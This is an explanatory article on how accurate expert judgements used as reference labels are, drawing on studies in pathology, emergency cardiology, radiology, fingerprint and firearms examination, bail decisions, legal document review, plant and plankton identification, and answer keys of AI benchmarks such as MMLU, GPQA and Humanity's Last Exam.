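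The most serious objection is that the reference is itself an opinion. Eric Walk of Roche Diagnostics noted that, without knowing which women later developed cancer, nobody can say which readings were correct. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge having no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict outcomes better than the participants' do. On 17 slides, the panel was initially divided and its final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one. Using the participants' diagnosis as the reference for those slides, or leaving them out, made little difference to the results. So the 75.3% does not depend on a few doubtful decisions by the panel, but this check does not test either group's diagnoses against outcomes.

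The study proves that pathologists disagree. On slides with one right answer, disagreement also means that someone made an error. But "over-interpretation" and "under-interpretation" describe how a diagnosis differs from the panel's, not from the truth.

Some of the disagreement is random error. According to figures cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who read the same biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis in 92% of cases of invasive cancer, 84% of DCIS and only 53% of atypia. The figure for atypia is barely higher than the rate at which Elmore's participants agreed with the panel. Individual pathologists also have lasting habits. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine breast pathologists graded the severity of DCIS on the same slides, and some tended to give lower grades and others higher ones. A panel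 with both kinds of reader may cancel out part of this bias, but a dataset graded by one pathologist will have that pathologist's bias throughout.

### Thirteen specialists and ten hard slides

Walk also objected that 95% of Elmore's participants had no fellowship training in breast pathology. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024) tested 13 leading breast pathologists from the United Kingdom and Ireland on a harder set of cases, ten biopsies on which a local group had failed to agree. The specialists judged only whether each biopsy showed atypia, then discussed the slides at two online meetings and judged them again.

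| Slide | Atypia, yes–no, before the meetings | Atypia, yes–no, after the meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8–5 | 8–3 |
| 2 | 11–2 | 9–2 |
| 3 | 0–13 | 0–11 |
| 4 | 7–6 | 3–6 |
| 5 | 9–4 | 11–0 |
| 6 | 13–0 | 11–0 |
| 7 | 10–3 | 3–6 |
| 8 | 8–5 | 7–2 |
| 9 | 11–2 | 11–0 |
| 10 | 7–6 | 5–4 |

Before the meetings, agreement was 64.1% and kappa 0.22, so the specialists did not agree much more often than they would by chance. Afterwards, agreement rose to 77.2% and kappa to 0.6. Fewer specialists voted the second time, which may account for some of the change. The majority switched sides on slides 4 and 7, so a dataset built from the first votes would label those slides differently from one built from the second.

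The specialists disagreed partly because they defined atypia differently. In healthy tissue of this kind, the cells line up in an orderly way, which pathologists call polarity. Some specialists counted a loss of polarity as a sign of atypia, while others counted it as a sign against, and looking more closely at the slide would not settle that difference.

For slide 1, however, a further stain helped by revealing a uniform population of abnormal cells, and the specialists then agreed that the lesion was atypical. Those who had voted "no" had probably made an error rather than just used a different definition.

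El Sheikh and colleagues did not try to decide who was "right" about the ten slides. They could not have used later events to decide, because they had selected only women whose follow-up procedure found nothing worse and whose next mammogram was normal. The answer still matters to patients because, under the British guidelines, a woman whose lesion shows no atypia returns to routine screening, while a woman with the form of atypia in question has a second procedure and then a mammogram every year for five years.

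The 64.1% applies to slides chosen for their difficulty, so it is a poor guide to how often specialists disagree in general. El Sheikh and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the share of such controversial cases was 4% and 16%. But the result does show that insufficient training is not the only cause of disagreement over atypia.

### Checking emergency doctors against what happened next

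*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) used patients' later health to check how well emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack (here, a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart). In the definitive test, a cardiologist passes an instrument into these arteries, injects dye and looks for the blockage on an X-ray. The test costs tens of thousands of dollars and can damage the kidneys or cause a stroke, so doctors cannot test everyone. Some patients have a cheaper stress test first.

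Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. They trained a program to predict, using only information available when a patient arrived, whether testing the patient would lead to treatment, usually a stent (a small tube that holds the artery open). They then applied the program to patients whose records it had not been trained on.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the program only to sort patients into groups by risk, and then looked at what had happened to the patients in each group. They did not assume that the program was right whenever it disagreed with a doctor, which would have repeated the fault of the early crowd studies, this time by presuming the expert wrong. Doctors had information that the program lacked, such as how ill a patient looked. When the program was given the electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity)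 for patients who had one, its estimate of the risk fell for 97.5% of them.

The evidence of *over-testing* comes from patients whom doctors did test. About 1% of the lowest-risk tenth went on to have treatment, compared with 55% of the highest-risk tenth. Mullainathan and Obermeyer converted these figures into the cost of saving one year of life. The average was $89,714, below the common American limit of $150,000. But the cost was about $1.35 million for the lowest-risk fifth, and 62% of all tests went to patients for whom it was predictably above the limit.

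Doctors also left most high-risk patients untested. Since these patients had no test results, Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted how many died, developed a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis of a heart attack within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is 2%. The rate was 15.6% in the highest-risk group, which made up 0.15% of untested patients. It was also above 2% in the next three groups, and the four groups together made up 6.9% of untested patients.

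The doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem in these patients. If they had recognised the danger but judged the patients too frail for treatment, they would still have ordered an ECG or a blood test for heart damage, since both are cheap and help with other decisions. Yet among high-risk untested patients who had no ECG, 4.3% suffered one of these events, and among those without the blood test, 6.6% did.

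The most direct evidence of *under-testing* comes from comparing shifts at the hospital. Doctors test more patients on some shifts than on others, and patients do not choose their shift. Across all patients, arriving on a shift with more testing made no significant difference to survival. For the highest-risk fifth, Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that arriving on the highest-testing shifts instead of the lowest-testing ones cut deaths over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. The comparison is not a randomised trial, and patients on different shifts may have differed in unrecorded ways. But if the shifts with more testing had simply provided better care overall, one would expect low-risk patients to have benefited too.

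### Why incentives cannot explain both mistakes

Economists often explain unnecessary tests by the way doctors are paid. Mullainathan and Obermeyer show with a simple model why this cannot be the whole story. Let b be a patient's true risk, h the doctor's estimate of it, and t the risk above which a test is worth its cost. Let v be the doctor's extra reason to test, such as a fee, on the same scale. A test is worthwhile if

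b > t,

but the doctor orders one if

h > t − v.

Suppose the doctor judges every risk correctly, so h = b. A fee for testing then lowers the threshold, and the doctor tests everyone who needs it plus some patients who do not. With t = 2% and v = 1%, for example, the unnecessary tests go to patients with risks between 1% and 2%, but no patient with a risk of 10% goes untested. A penalty for testing would cause only under-testing. A doctor who tests low-risk patients but leaves high-risk ones untested must therefore have misjudged some risks.

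A hospital could still show both patterns if some of its doctors had a reason to test too much and others too little. There is some evidence against this. Even in the quarter of shifts with the most testing, staff tested 3.0% of the lowest-risk patients but only 32.3% of the highest-risk ones, a combination that a lower threshold alone does not produce.

The misjudgements were also systematic. Doctors were 16 percentage points more likely to test patients with chest pain, the best-known symptom of a heart attack, than other patients at the same predicted risk. The model that best predicted the doctors' decisions used 49 pieces of information, whereas the one that best predicted the test results used 224. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that doctors rely on too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms. A second doctor with the same picture of risk would probably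 repeat these errors.

The study's outcomes still depend partly on doctors' opinions. It counted a test as positive if a cardiologist went on to treat the patient, and cardiologists may treat too readily. That would make the tests look more useful than they were, so it cannot explain the over-testing. The data on deaths, however, came from government records. The main results are from one hospital, but Mullainathan and Obermeyer found both patterns again in 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, although those records contained no ECGs or shift times.

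A decision to test depends on the threshold for testing as well as on the estimated risk, so it is not quite a diagnosis. If developers who use hospital records as labels treated "no test ordered" as "no heart attack", they would label the overlooked patients as healthy and penalise a system that flagged them.

### Knee pain that the X-ray grade does not explain

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joint, by looking for standard features on an X-ray. The usual scale, Kellgren–Lawrence, runs from 0 to 4. Black patients, and patients with less money or education, report more pain on average than other patients with the same grade. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, this led some people to suspect causes outside the knee, such as stress. But the grade might also be missing causes of pain inside the knee.

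In 2021, researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley published a test of this second possibility. They trained a neural network to predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients reported, rather than what grades radiologists gave. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that the researchers used 2,877 people for training and another 1,295 for checking the results. They then used the network's prediction as a new measure of disease severity.

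To compare the two measures, the researchers estimated the gap in pain that remained between groups after allowing for severity. One can write this as

pain = a + d × group + c × severity,

where "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, and d is the remaining gap. If the severity measure captures whatever makes one group's knees hurt more, d shrinks towards zero. The radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of the racial gap, and the network's measure for 43%. If the original gap were 10 points on a pain scale, it would be 9.1 points after allowing for the grade and 5.7 after allowing for the network's measure. The results for patients with lower incomes and less education were similar. According to *Assessing Pain Research*, the network also predicted patients' pain 61% better than the traditional measures.

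The network's only input was the X-rays, so the images must contain information about pain that the grades leave out. As a measure of painful disease, the grade has a systematic error, because it understates severity more for Black and poorer patients than for others. This can have serious consequences, because doctors use severity to help decide who should have a knee replacement.

The radiologists may still have read the X-rays correctly and applied the scale perfectly. In that case, the error comes from using the scale to measure something it does not capture. A second radiologist would then give the same grade, so comparing experts with each other would not reveal the problem.

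Reported pain is also an imperfect reference, because two people may describe the same pain differently. The network might also predict pain from signs of a patient's background in the X-ray, in which case part of the 43% would be unrelated to knee damage. Either way, more than half of the racial gap remains unexplained. The network also did worse when the researchers left Black, lower-income or less-educated patients out of the training data than when they left out the same number of other people.

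### Who labels the images for approved eye software?

Despite such findings, developers of medical AI still rely mainly on readings by experts, often very few of them. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) examined the published evidence for 36 programs that analyse images of the eye. Regulators in Europe, Australia or the United States had approved each program, most often for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Researchers had tested the programs' diagnostic accuracy on 167 datasets.

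| Graders per image | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 29 | 17% |
| Two | 43 | 26% |
| Three or more | 41 | 25% |
| Not stated | 54 | 32% |

If a dataset has only one grader, there are no disagreements to count, so nobody can work out even a minimum error rate from its labels. When the number of graders is not reported, readers cannot tell whether a label is one person's opinion or the result of a long discussion.

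Most studies gave the graders' profession, but many described them only as "trained", "experienced" or "experts", without saying how long they had practised or how well they knew the task. The graders typically worked from the same image as the program. If a photograph does not show some of the damage, both will miss it, and the program's answer will be counted as correct. Only a few datasets avoided this by using a direct examination of the eye or a more extensive set of photographs.

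Where graders disagreed, some teams had them discuss the image until they reached a consensus, while others took a majority vote or asked a senior clinician to decide. More questionably, some of the studies with a single grader sought a further opinion only on images where the program and the grader disagreed. This can raise the program's score but never lower it, because, as in the CAMELYON review, nobody looks again at the cases on which the program and the grader agree. If the two disagree on 100 of 1,000 images and the further expert sides with the program on 40 of them, the program's score rises from 90% to 94%. If the expert sides with the grader every time, it stays at 90%.

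## How accurate are expert judgements in law and forensic science?

Experts in the legal system make judgements that researchers have to check in different ways. A fingerprint examiner decides whether two prints came from the same finger, and researchers can test this with prints whose source they know. A judge considering whether to release a defendant before trial predicts whether that person will return to court, and researchers can compare the prediction with what happens later. A lawyer sorting a company's emails decides whether each one is relevant to the other side's request. Relevance, unlike the source of a print or a defendant's return, depends on how lawyers read the request, so researchers can check these decisions only against those of other lawyers.

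### Fingerprints of known origin

A fingerprint left at a crime scene, called a latent print, is often small, smudged or distorted. An examiner decides whether it is clear enough to use and then compares it with a print taken from a known person. The examiner can answer identification (the same finger left both prints), exclusion (different fingers did) or inconclusive. Examiners base these answers on their expertise rather than on a numerical standard.

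A *black-box study* tests examiners on pairs of prints of known origin. Every pair is therefore a seed case, and the researchers can check the examiners' answers, which nobody can do in a real case. The study is called "black-box" because the researchers record what the examiners answer but not how they reached it. A *false positive* is an identification of prints from different fingers, and a *false negative* is an exclusion of prints from the same finger.

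*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery et al., 2011) describes the first large study of this kind. Ulery and colleagues gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each from a pool of 744. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, they searched an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that resembled the latent ones. The examiners made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.1%. When the prints came from the same finger, they made 450 false negatives, a rate of 7.5%. Although 65% of the examiners said they were not aware of having wrongly excluded a print since their training, 85% did so at least once in the test.

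The examiners were clearly more prone to miss matches than to declare false ones, partly because an exclusion usually requires less information than an identification. Ulery and colleagues also mention that examiners regard false positives as the more serious mistake. The matching pairs also included more poor-quality prints, so the examiners' habits do not account for the whole difference.

No two examiners made the same false positive error, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six. Examiners more often made the same false negative error. If these errors had been spread randomly across the matching pairs, two examiners would both have excluded about 0.56% of those pairs (7.5% of 7.5%). Ulery and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 0.85%, because more examiners erred on some pairs than on others. In most of the pairs with the most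 false negatives, distortion made the ridges seem to flow in a different pattern.

A court cannot tell from these two rates alone how likely it is that a particular identification is wrong, because that also depends on how often examiners compare prints that really match. In this study, more than half of the comparisons involved matching prints, and 99.8% of the identifications were correct. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 comparisons involved matching prints, as might happen when a database supplies many candidates for each latent print. At the study's rates, examiners would correctly identify about 61 of the 100 and wrongly identify about 15 of the other 9,900. About one identification in five would be wrong, before any second examiner checked it.

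Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions*, repeated the exercise with the FBI's newer and larger database. Each of the 156 examiners received 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs without being told the proportion, as To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. The examiners gave 14,224 responses.

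| Response | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Latent print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

These are shares of all responses, including those where the examiner judged the latent print too poor to use. Excluding those responses, as Ulery and colleagues did, the false negative rate is about 5.0% and the false positive rate is still about 0.2%. Again, no two examiners made the same false positive, but different examiners repeated 15% of the false negatives. One participant made most of the false positives. Without that person, the rate would have been less than half as high, so the result depends heavily on who takes part.

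For this reason, neither study's figures are a reliable estimate of the whole profession's error rate. Most of the participants in the 2011 study were volunteers, and all of them knew they were being tested, which may have made them more careful than usual. On the other hand, they worked alone, while a laboratory can have a second examiner verify a result before reporting it.

### Counting inconclusive answers

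American judges ordinarily consider a technique's error rate when deciding whether to admit forensic evidence, as *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains. But the rate depends on how one counts inconclusive answers. Suppose examiners comparing prints from different fingers give d wrong identifications, e inconclusive answers and f correct exclusions. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, recalculated the 2011 fingerprint results under several rules, including these three.

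| Inconclusive answers | False positive rate | Result | False negatives by the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the total but are not errors | d / (d + e + f) | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Left out | d / (d + f) | 0.2% | 14.2% |
| Count as errors | (d + e) / (d + e + f) | 21% | 55% |

Researchers have proposed nearly every possible rule for counting inconclusive answers in error rates, according to *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*. Ulery and colleagues do not count them as errors, because they reserve that word for answers that contradict the known origin of the fingerprints. They also note that there is no absolute criterion for whether a print contains enough information to reach a conclusion.

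Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objects that this rule in effect treats inconclusive answers as correct. In a handwriting study, examiners wrongly attributed samples by different writers to one person in 114 of 3,713 decisions (3.1%). Leaving out the inconclusive answers raises this rate to 3.6%. The handwriting researchers replied in *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) that they do not count inconclusive answers as correct either, since they also lower the rate of correct conclusions.

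Both sides are right about the arithmetic, but the false positive rate alone can mislead readers. Suppose two examiners each judge 100 pairs of prints from different fingers and make two false positives. One correctly excludes the other 98 pairs, while the other excludes 18 and calls 80 inconclusive. The first rule divides by all 100 pairs, so both examiners have an error rate of 2%. If we leave out the inconclusive answers, the rates are 2% and 10%, which better reflects how reliable each examiner's definite answers are.

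But leaving out inconclusive answers can also produce absurd results. The FBI does not allow its examiners to conclude from fine marks alone that different guns fired two bullets, unless they have a gun of the same make and model. Other laboratories may have the same policy. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* tested 173 examiners from outside the FBI and estimated a false positive rate of 0.656% for bullets. Some of these examiners never ruled out a match on the basis of fine marks, so when they compared bullets from different guns, their only definite answers were their few mistakes. Luby and Kadane show that this group therefore has a false positive rate of 100% when inconclusive answers are left out.

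Counting every inconclusive answer as an error is also too harsh, because some prints really do contain too little information. Luby and Kadane suggest dividing the inconclusive answers between the examiners and the test material. They calculate how much examiners differ in how often they answer "inconclusive" (the variance V_E), and how much pairs differ in how often they receive that answer (V_P). The share they attribute to the examiners is

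V_E / (V_E + V_P).

Suppose eight examiners judge the same four pairs and a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. The share attributed to the examiners is 1 if two of them call every pair inconclusive and the others never do, and 0 if all eight call the same pair inconclusive and no other. Real results fall in between. In the fingerprint study, everyone who saw a given pair often agreed on whether it allowed a conclusion. Among the firearms examiners, some always reached a conclusion about the bullets and others did so less than 10% of the time, which suggests that more of their inconclusive answers were due to the examiners. The method cannot detect an error that all examiners make. If they are all too cautious about the same blurred print, it attributes their inconclusive answers to the print.

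No single rule suits every purpose, so researchers should publish all the counts, as in the table of responses from the 2025 study. Dataset creators should do the same when experts may answer "cannot tell". If they drop those cases, they remove many of the hardest ones, and the experts' error rate on the remaining labels will be lower than on ordinary cases.

### Whether a judge's predictions can be right

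Judges in New York City decide whether to release defendants before trial or to set conditions, such as bail, that may keep them in jail. They are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Even so, researchers cannot easily tell whether a judge has misjudged that risk. The judge may have learned something in the courtroom that is missing from the records, or may be more reluctant to detain some people than others who pose the same risk. Researchers also face a *selective-outcome problem* because they can see whether released defendants returned to court, but not whether detained defendants would have.

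In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a test that allows for all three difficulties. Like the study of emergency doctors and heart attacks, it compares decisions with what happened afterwards. It checks whether any consistent preferences, combined with accurate beliefs about risk, could explain a judge's decisions. If none could, the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

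Let p be the probability that a defendant would fail to appear. Let a be the cost, in the judge's eyes, of releasing someone who then fails to appear, and b the cost of detaining someone who would have come back. The judge should release the defendant if

p × a < (1 − p) × b,

which is the same as p < t, where t = b / (a + b). A lenient judge has a high threshold t and a strict judge a low one. Rambachan does not need to know t. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, then in any group of defendants the people released have risks of at most t, and the people detained have risks of at least t. So for any two groups to which the judge applies the same threshold,

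failure rate of those released in group 1 ≤ t ≤ failure rate of those detained in group 2.

This still holds if the judge has extra information from the courtroom. That information changes which defendants the judge releases, but if each of them has a risk below t, their average risk is also below t. If people released from one group fail to appear more often than people detained from another would have, no threshold is consistent with the judge's decisions, and the judge has ranked the defendants wrongly.

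No one knows what share of detained defendants would have absconded if released. Without some limit on that share, no judge could fail the test, because every detained defendant might have absconded. Rambachan can set a limit because New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random within each courtroom and shift. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, and the lenient ones release many people whom a strict judge would have detained.

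In an invented example, a strict judge and a lenient judge both see defendants with clean records. The strict judge detains 40% of them, and another 10% are released and fail to appear. The lenient judge detains only 10%, and 18% are released and fail to appear. Even if everyone the lenient judge detained would have absconded, at most 28% of this group would fail to appear if all were released. The strict judge's released defendants account for 10 of those 28 percentage points, which leaves at most 18 points for the 40% who were detained, a failure rate of at most 45%. Suppose also that, among people with a history of missed court dates, 50% of those the strict judge released failed to appear. The strict judge's risk threshold for detention would then have to be at least 50% and at most 45%, which is impossible.

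Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, 243,118 cases in all. A program trained on other judges' cases sorted the defendants into ten levels of predicted risk. Between 20% and 32% of the judges failed the test, depending on which defendant characteristics Rambachan allowed to affect the judges' preferences. These figures include a correction for the risk of false alarms from testing many judges. Without the correction, about half failed.

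At least five of the 25 busiest New York judges make such mistakes. This is usually summarised as at least 20% of New York judges, though the figure covers only those 25. It is a minimum because the test detects only decisions that no permitted preferences could explain, so a judge who passes may still predict badly.

The judges who failed reacted too little to differences in risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants more alike than they should have. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports that each judge's clearest violation involved the two lowest or two highest levels of risk. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the six levels in between, every judge passed. Rambachan estimates that letting a program decide only the cases at the extremes of risk would do at least as well as the judges, but that letting it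 decide every case could do worse, depending on how one weighs unnecessary detention against missed court dates.

The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the judge's preferences vary only with characteristics that Rambachan allows for, such as race and age or race and the seriousness of the charge. Any other characteristic can affect the decision only through the predicted risk. Rambachan and Ludwig give family circumstances as an example of how this could fail. Suppose that parents of young children miss court more often and that judges are also especially reluctant to jail them. Releasing these parents while detaining safer defendants would then look like a prediction mistake, even if the judge predicted the risks correctly.

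The assignment of judges must also be close to random, and Rambachan's checks supported this overall and in every subgroup except young black defendants. Judges may have considered other dangers despite their instructions, but when Rambachan and Ludwig allowed for judges weighing missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime separately, at least 20% of judges still failed the test. All the cases predate New York's 2019 bail reforms, so the figures may not describe its judges today.

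### Lawyers who review the same documents twice

In American lawsuits and government investigations, a company often has to hand over every *responsive* document, meaning every document that falls within the other side's request. When the telephone company Verizon bought its rival MCI, the Justice Department requested documents, and 225 lawyers spent about four months reviewing 1.6 million items at a cost of $13.6 million.

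About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers reread a random sample of 5,000 of these documents without seeing the original decisions. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, compared the results. Oot, a senior lawyer at Verizon, made the final decision on the 1,487 documents on which the teams disagreed.

| Reviewers | Documents called responsive | Overlap with the original 488 |
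|---|---|---|
| Original lawyers | 488 (9.8%) | |
| Team A | 1,209 (24.2%) | 238 |
| Team B | 1,438 (28.8%) | 263 |
| Both teams after Oot's decisions | 955 (19.1%) | 216 |

The two new teams agreed with each other on 70.3% of the documents. They would have agreed on 61% by chance, so kappa was only 0.24. If every document has one right answer, their disagreements mean that at least 15% of the two teams' decisions were wrong. Team A agreed with the original review on 75.6% of the documents and Team B on 72.0%, but a reviewer who called every document non-responsive would have agreed with it on 90%.

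Inattention during the long review probably caused some of the disagreement, but random slips are unlikely to explain why both new teams called more than twice as many documents responsive as the original lawyers did. The new reviewers apparently read the request more broadly. Lawyers may have good reasons to read a request narrowly, such as the risk of handing over a damaging document, or broadly, such as the risk of being challenged for holding too much back. Roitblat and colleagues conclude that they lack a firm enough basis to say which documents were truly relevant.

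### Difference of opinion or human error?

Some lawyers went further and argued that relevance is too subjective for a reference standard to be possible. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, replied that disagreement alone does not prove this. They showed eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, 25 drawings of the letter T and asked which were taller than they were wide. Rulers were not allowed, but the two lengths always differed by more than 5%, so every T had a definite answer. The participants gave nine different sets of answers and got between 48% and 96% right. Two of them gave identical answers and were wrong on the same eight Ts.

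Grossman and Cormack then examined disputed judgements from a 2009 exercise run by the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which compares search methods. Law students and contract lawyers had judged 49,285 documents against seven mock requests. Teams testing their search methods could appeal to the senior lawyer who had written detailed guidelines for that request. The teams appealed 2,976 judgements, and the senior lawyers overturned 2,652 of them.

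For each request, Grossman and Cormack sampled up to 50 overturned judgements in each direction and decided whether each document was clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive or arguable. They thought the senior lawyer was clearly right about almost 90% of the documents and clearly wrong about roughly 5%. They considered about 5% arguable, although they had expected most to be. For a request about destroying documents, for example, one reviewer had misjudged a message in which "rip it to shreds" was a figure of speech. A message about deleting spare copies of a list was arguable, because the guidelines did not make clear whether this counted as destruction.

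This is good evidence that lawyers can make plain mistakes about relevance once it has been defined in writing. But the 90% figure is probably too high for disagreements in general, because Grossman and Cormack looked only at successful appeals, where both the search team and the senior lawyer had already rejected the first reviewer's answer. Teams may also have been less likely to appeal over a document that could go either way. Both researchers had been involved in the TREC exercise, so they were not neutral judges of its senior lawyers.

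Grossman had been the senior lawyer for the request about destroying documents. Cormack reviewed a sample of her decisions, disagreed with one and called nine arguable. When she judged these ten documents again without seeing the earlier answers, she repeated her decision on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. These were the most doubtful documents in the sample, so her overall consistency must have been much better. But a dataset with only her first answers would not show that these ten labels were less certain than the others.

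*I Beg to Differ* (2023), Daniel Braun's survey of how the creators of legal datasets for machine learning handle disagreement, suggests that most legal datasets have this defect. In every dataset Braun analysed, the creators had removed all traces of disagreement from the published labels, and they often explained little about how they had chosen the final labels. Other researchers cannot repeat Grossman and Cormack's check on these datasets because they do not know which documents the annotators disagreed about.

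## How reliable are specialists' identifications, answer keys and reviews in science?

Scientists also supply reference labels. A biologist names the species of a specimen, a physicist writes an exam question and its answer, and reviewers decide whether a paper is good enough to publish. The first two are easier to check than the third. A botanist can re-examine a pressed plant a century later, and another physicist can work through the question, but there is no accepted test of whether a paper deserved publication.

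### Naming the same plankton twice

Dinoflagellates are single-celled plankton. Some species produce toxins that build up in shellfish, so shellfish farmers depend on people who can recognise those species under a microscope. This is difficult because members of one species vary in shape and can look like members of another.

Culverhouse, Williams and colleagues (2003), in *Do experts make mistakes?*, compared people with automatic classifiers on this task. They concluded that trained staff can be expected to repeat their own answers on 67% to 83% of specimens, but to reach a consensus with each other on only 43%. If every specimen has one correct name, someone who changes their answer on 17% to 33% of specimens must be wrong in at least 8.5% to 16.5% of their readings. The lower consensus figure suggests that people also differ from each other in consistent ways, although consensus is harder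 to reach when more people have to agree.

Experts who routinely distinguish particular species did better, with accuracies of 84% to 95%. The automatic methods of the time performed about as well as people.

Culverhouse has suggested several psychological causes. People can hold only five to nine items in short-term memory, and fatigue and boredom can push their error rate above 50%. They also favour labels they have just used (a recency effect) and see the species they expect to find in the sample ("positivity bias"). The consistency figures do not measure how much each cause contributes.

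Fatigue probably adds mostly random error, but expectation produces systematic error. Colleagues who know where a sample came from will expect the same species, so they can easily make the same error. The medical students made a similar mistake when they read a relation into a sentence because they knew it held in reality.

### A century of names for African gingers

Botanists keep dried plants in collections called herbaria. When they identify a specimen, they attach a slip with the name and usually the date, and they leave the older slips in place. Herbaria therefore preserve the kind of disagreement between experts that creators of legal datasets tend to delete.

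*Widespread mistaken identity in tropical plant collections* (Goodwin, Harris and colleagues, 2015) used these slips to study *Aframomum*, a genus of African gingers. Two botanists had revised the whole genus between 1998 and 2014, bringing specimens from 40 herbaria in 21 countries to Edinburgh to compare them. Goodwin and colleagues took the names in that revision as the reference and checked every earlier name against them. Their supplement gives the results by decade for specimens with complete dates, of which there were 1,779 by the end.

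| Decade | Correct | Genus or family only | Synonym | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–09 | 12% | 4% | 11% | 73% |
| 1950–59 | 12% | 31% | 14% | 44% |
| 1980–89 | 37% | 31% | 8% | 23% |
| 2000–09 | 42% | 32% | 8% | 18% |

The study is best known for finding that at least 58% of the specimens had the wrong name before the revision. That figure is the sum of the last three columns, so it includes incomplete names, such as "*Aframomum*" alone, and synonyms, which botanists now replace with another name for the same species. Only 18% of the specimens in the last row had a plainly wrong name, or about 26% of those that someone had identified to species.

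Some specimens were given the wrong name because the correct one did not exist yet. In 1945 a botanist identified a specimen from 1938 as *Aframomum alboviolaceum*. Another botanist decided in 1976 that it fitted no known species, and the revision later described it as a new one, *Aframomum lutarium*. Goodwin and colleagues blame the high error rate mainly on botanists defining species piecemeal from the few specimens they had, and on a shortage of specialists to revise whole groups.

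The reference is still the opinion of two taxonomists, one of whom, David Harris, is also an author of the study. The share of correct names reaches 100% in 2014 by definition, and a later revision could change some of the names again.

Collectors often divide one gathering of plant material between several herbaria. A second test compared the names these herbaria gave to the same gathering, so it did not rely on a revision. Goodwin and colleagues found 9,222 such collections of dipterocarps, a family of tropical trees, and 29.1% of them had different names in different herbaria. In each mismatch, at least one name must be wrong, incomplete or out of date.

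Goodwin and colleagues argue that more than half of all tropical plant specimens may have the wrong name. This is a large extrapolation from one thoroughly studied genus. A writer for the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh would have guessed about 20% before the study and now accepts "well over half", but expects some groups to differ. The blog iPhylo (2015) complained that Goodwin and colleagues had not published their data, which makes the result harder to check.

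### Answer keys for AI exams

AI developers often test language models with exam questions. The answer key is the reference standard, so a model loses a point whenever its answer differs from the key.

MMLU, one of the most widely used exams for language models, consists of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions that students collected from practice tests and other online sources. For MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues had experts recheck 100 questions in each of its 57 subjects. They estimated that between 6% and 7% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong key, an unclear question or more than one correct option. In virology the figure was 57%. *Lie to Me* (2026) also lists professional medicine and college mathematics among the subjects where errors are concentrated. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how far one can trust a score in a particular subject.

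Experts wrote the questions in two later exams specifically to test AI. For GPQA, David Rein and colleagues hired people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in biology, physics or chemistry. One expert wrote a question, and another in the same field answered it and suggested changes. After the writer revised it, a third expert answered the new version. Three people from other fields then tried it with full access to the web. The experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised afterwards. The people from other fields chose it 34% of the time.

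Most developers use the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. A question normally qualified only if both checking experts and at most one of the three outsiders answered it correctly. This filters out wrong keys well, because a wrong key passes only if both experts choose the same wrong answer as the writer. It also removes correctly keyed questions that were too hard for one of the experts.

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) used a different filter, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, and they first had to try their questions on several leading AI models. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, while at most one could get a multiple-choice question right. About 13,000 questions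 passed in more than 70,000 attempts, and reviewers with graduate degrees helped select the 2,500 that the organisers published.

The reviewers checked that the questions followed the guidelines, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. Many answers therefore depended on the judgement of the person who wrote the question, who could win a prize for it.

### Why screening against AI models concentrates wrong keys

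If a question has a wrong key, a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks difficult and passes the screening. A question with a correct key passes only if it is too hard for the models.
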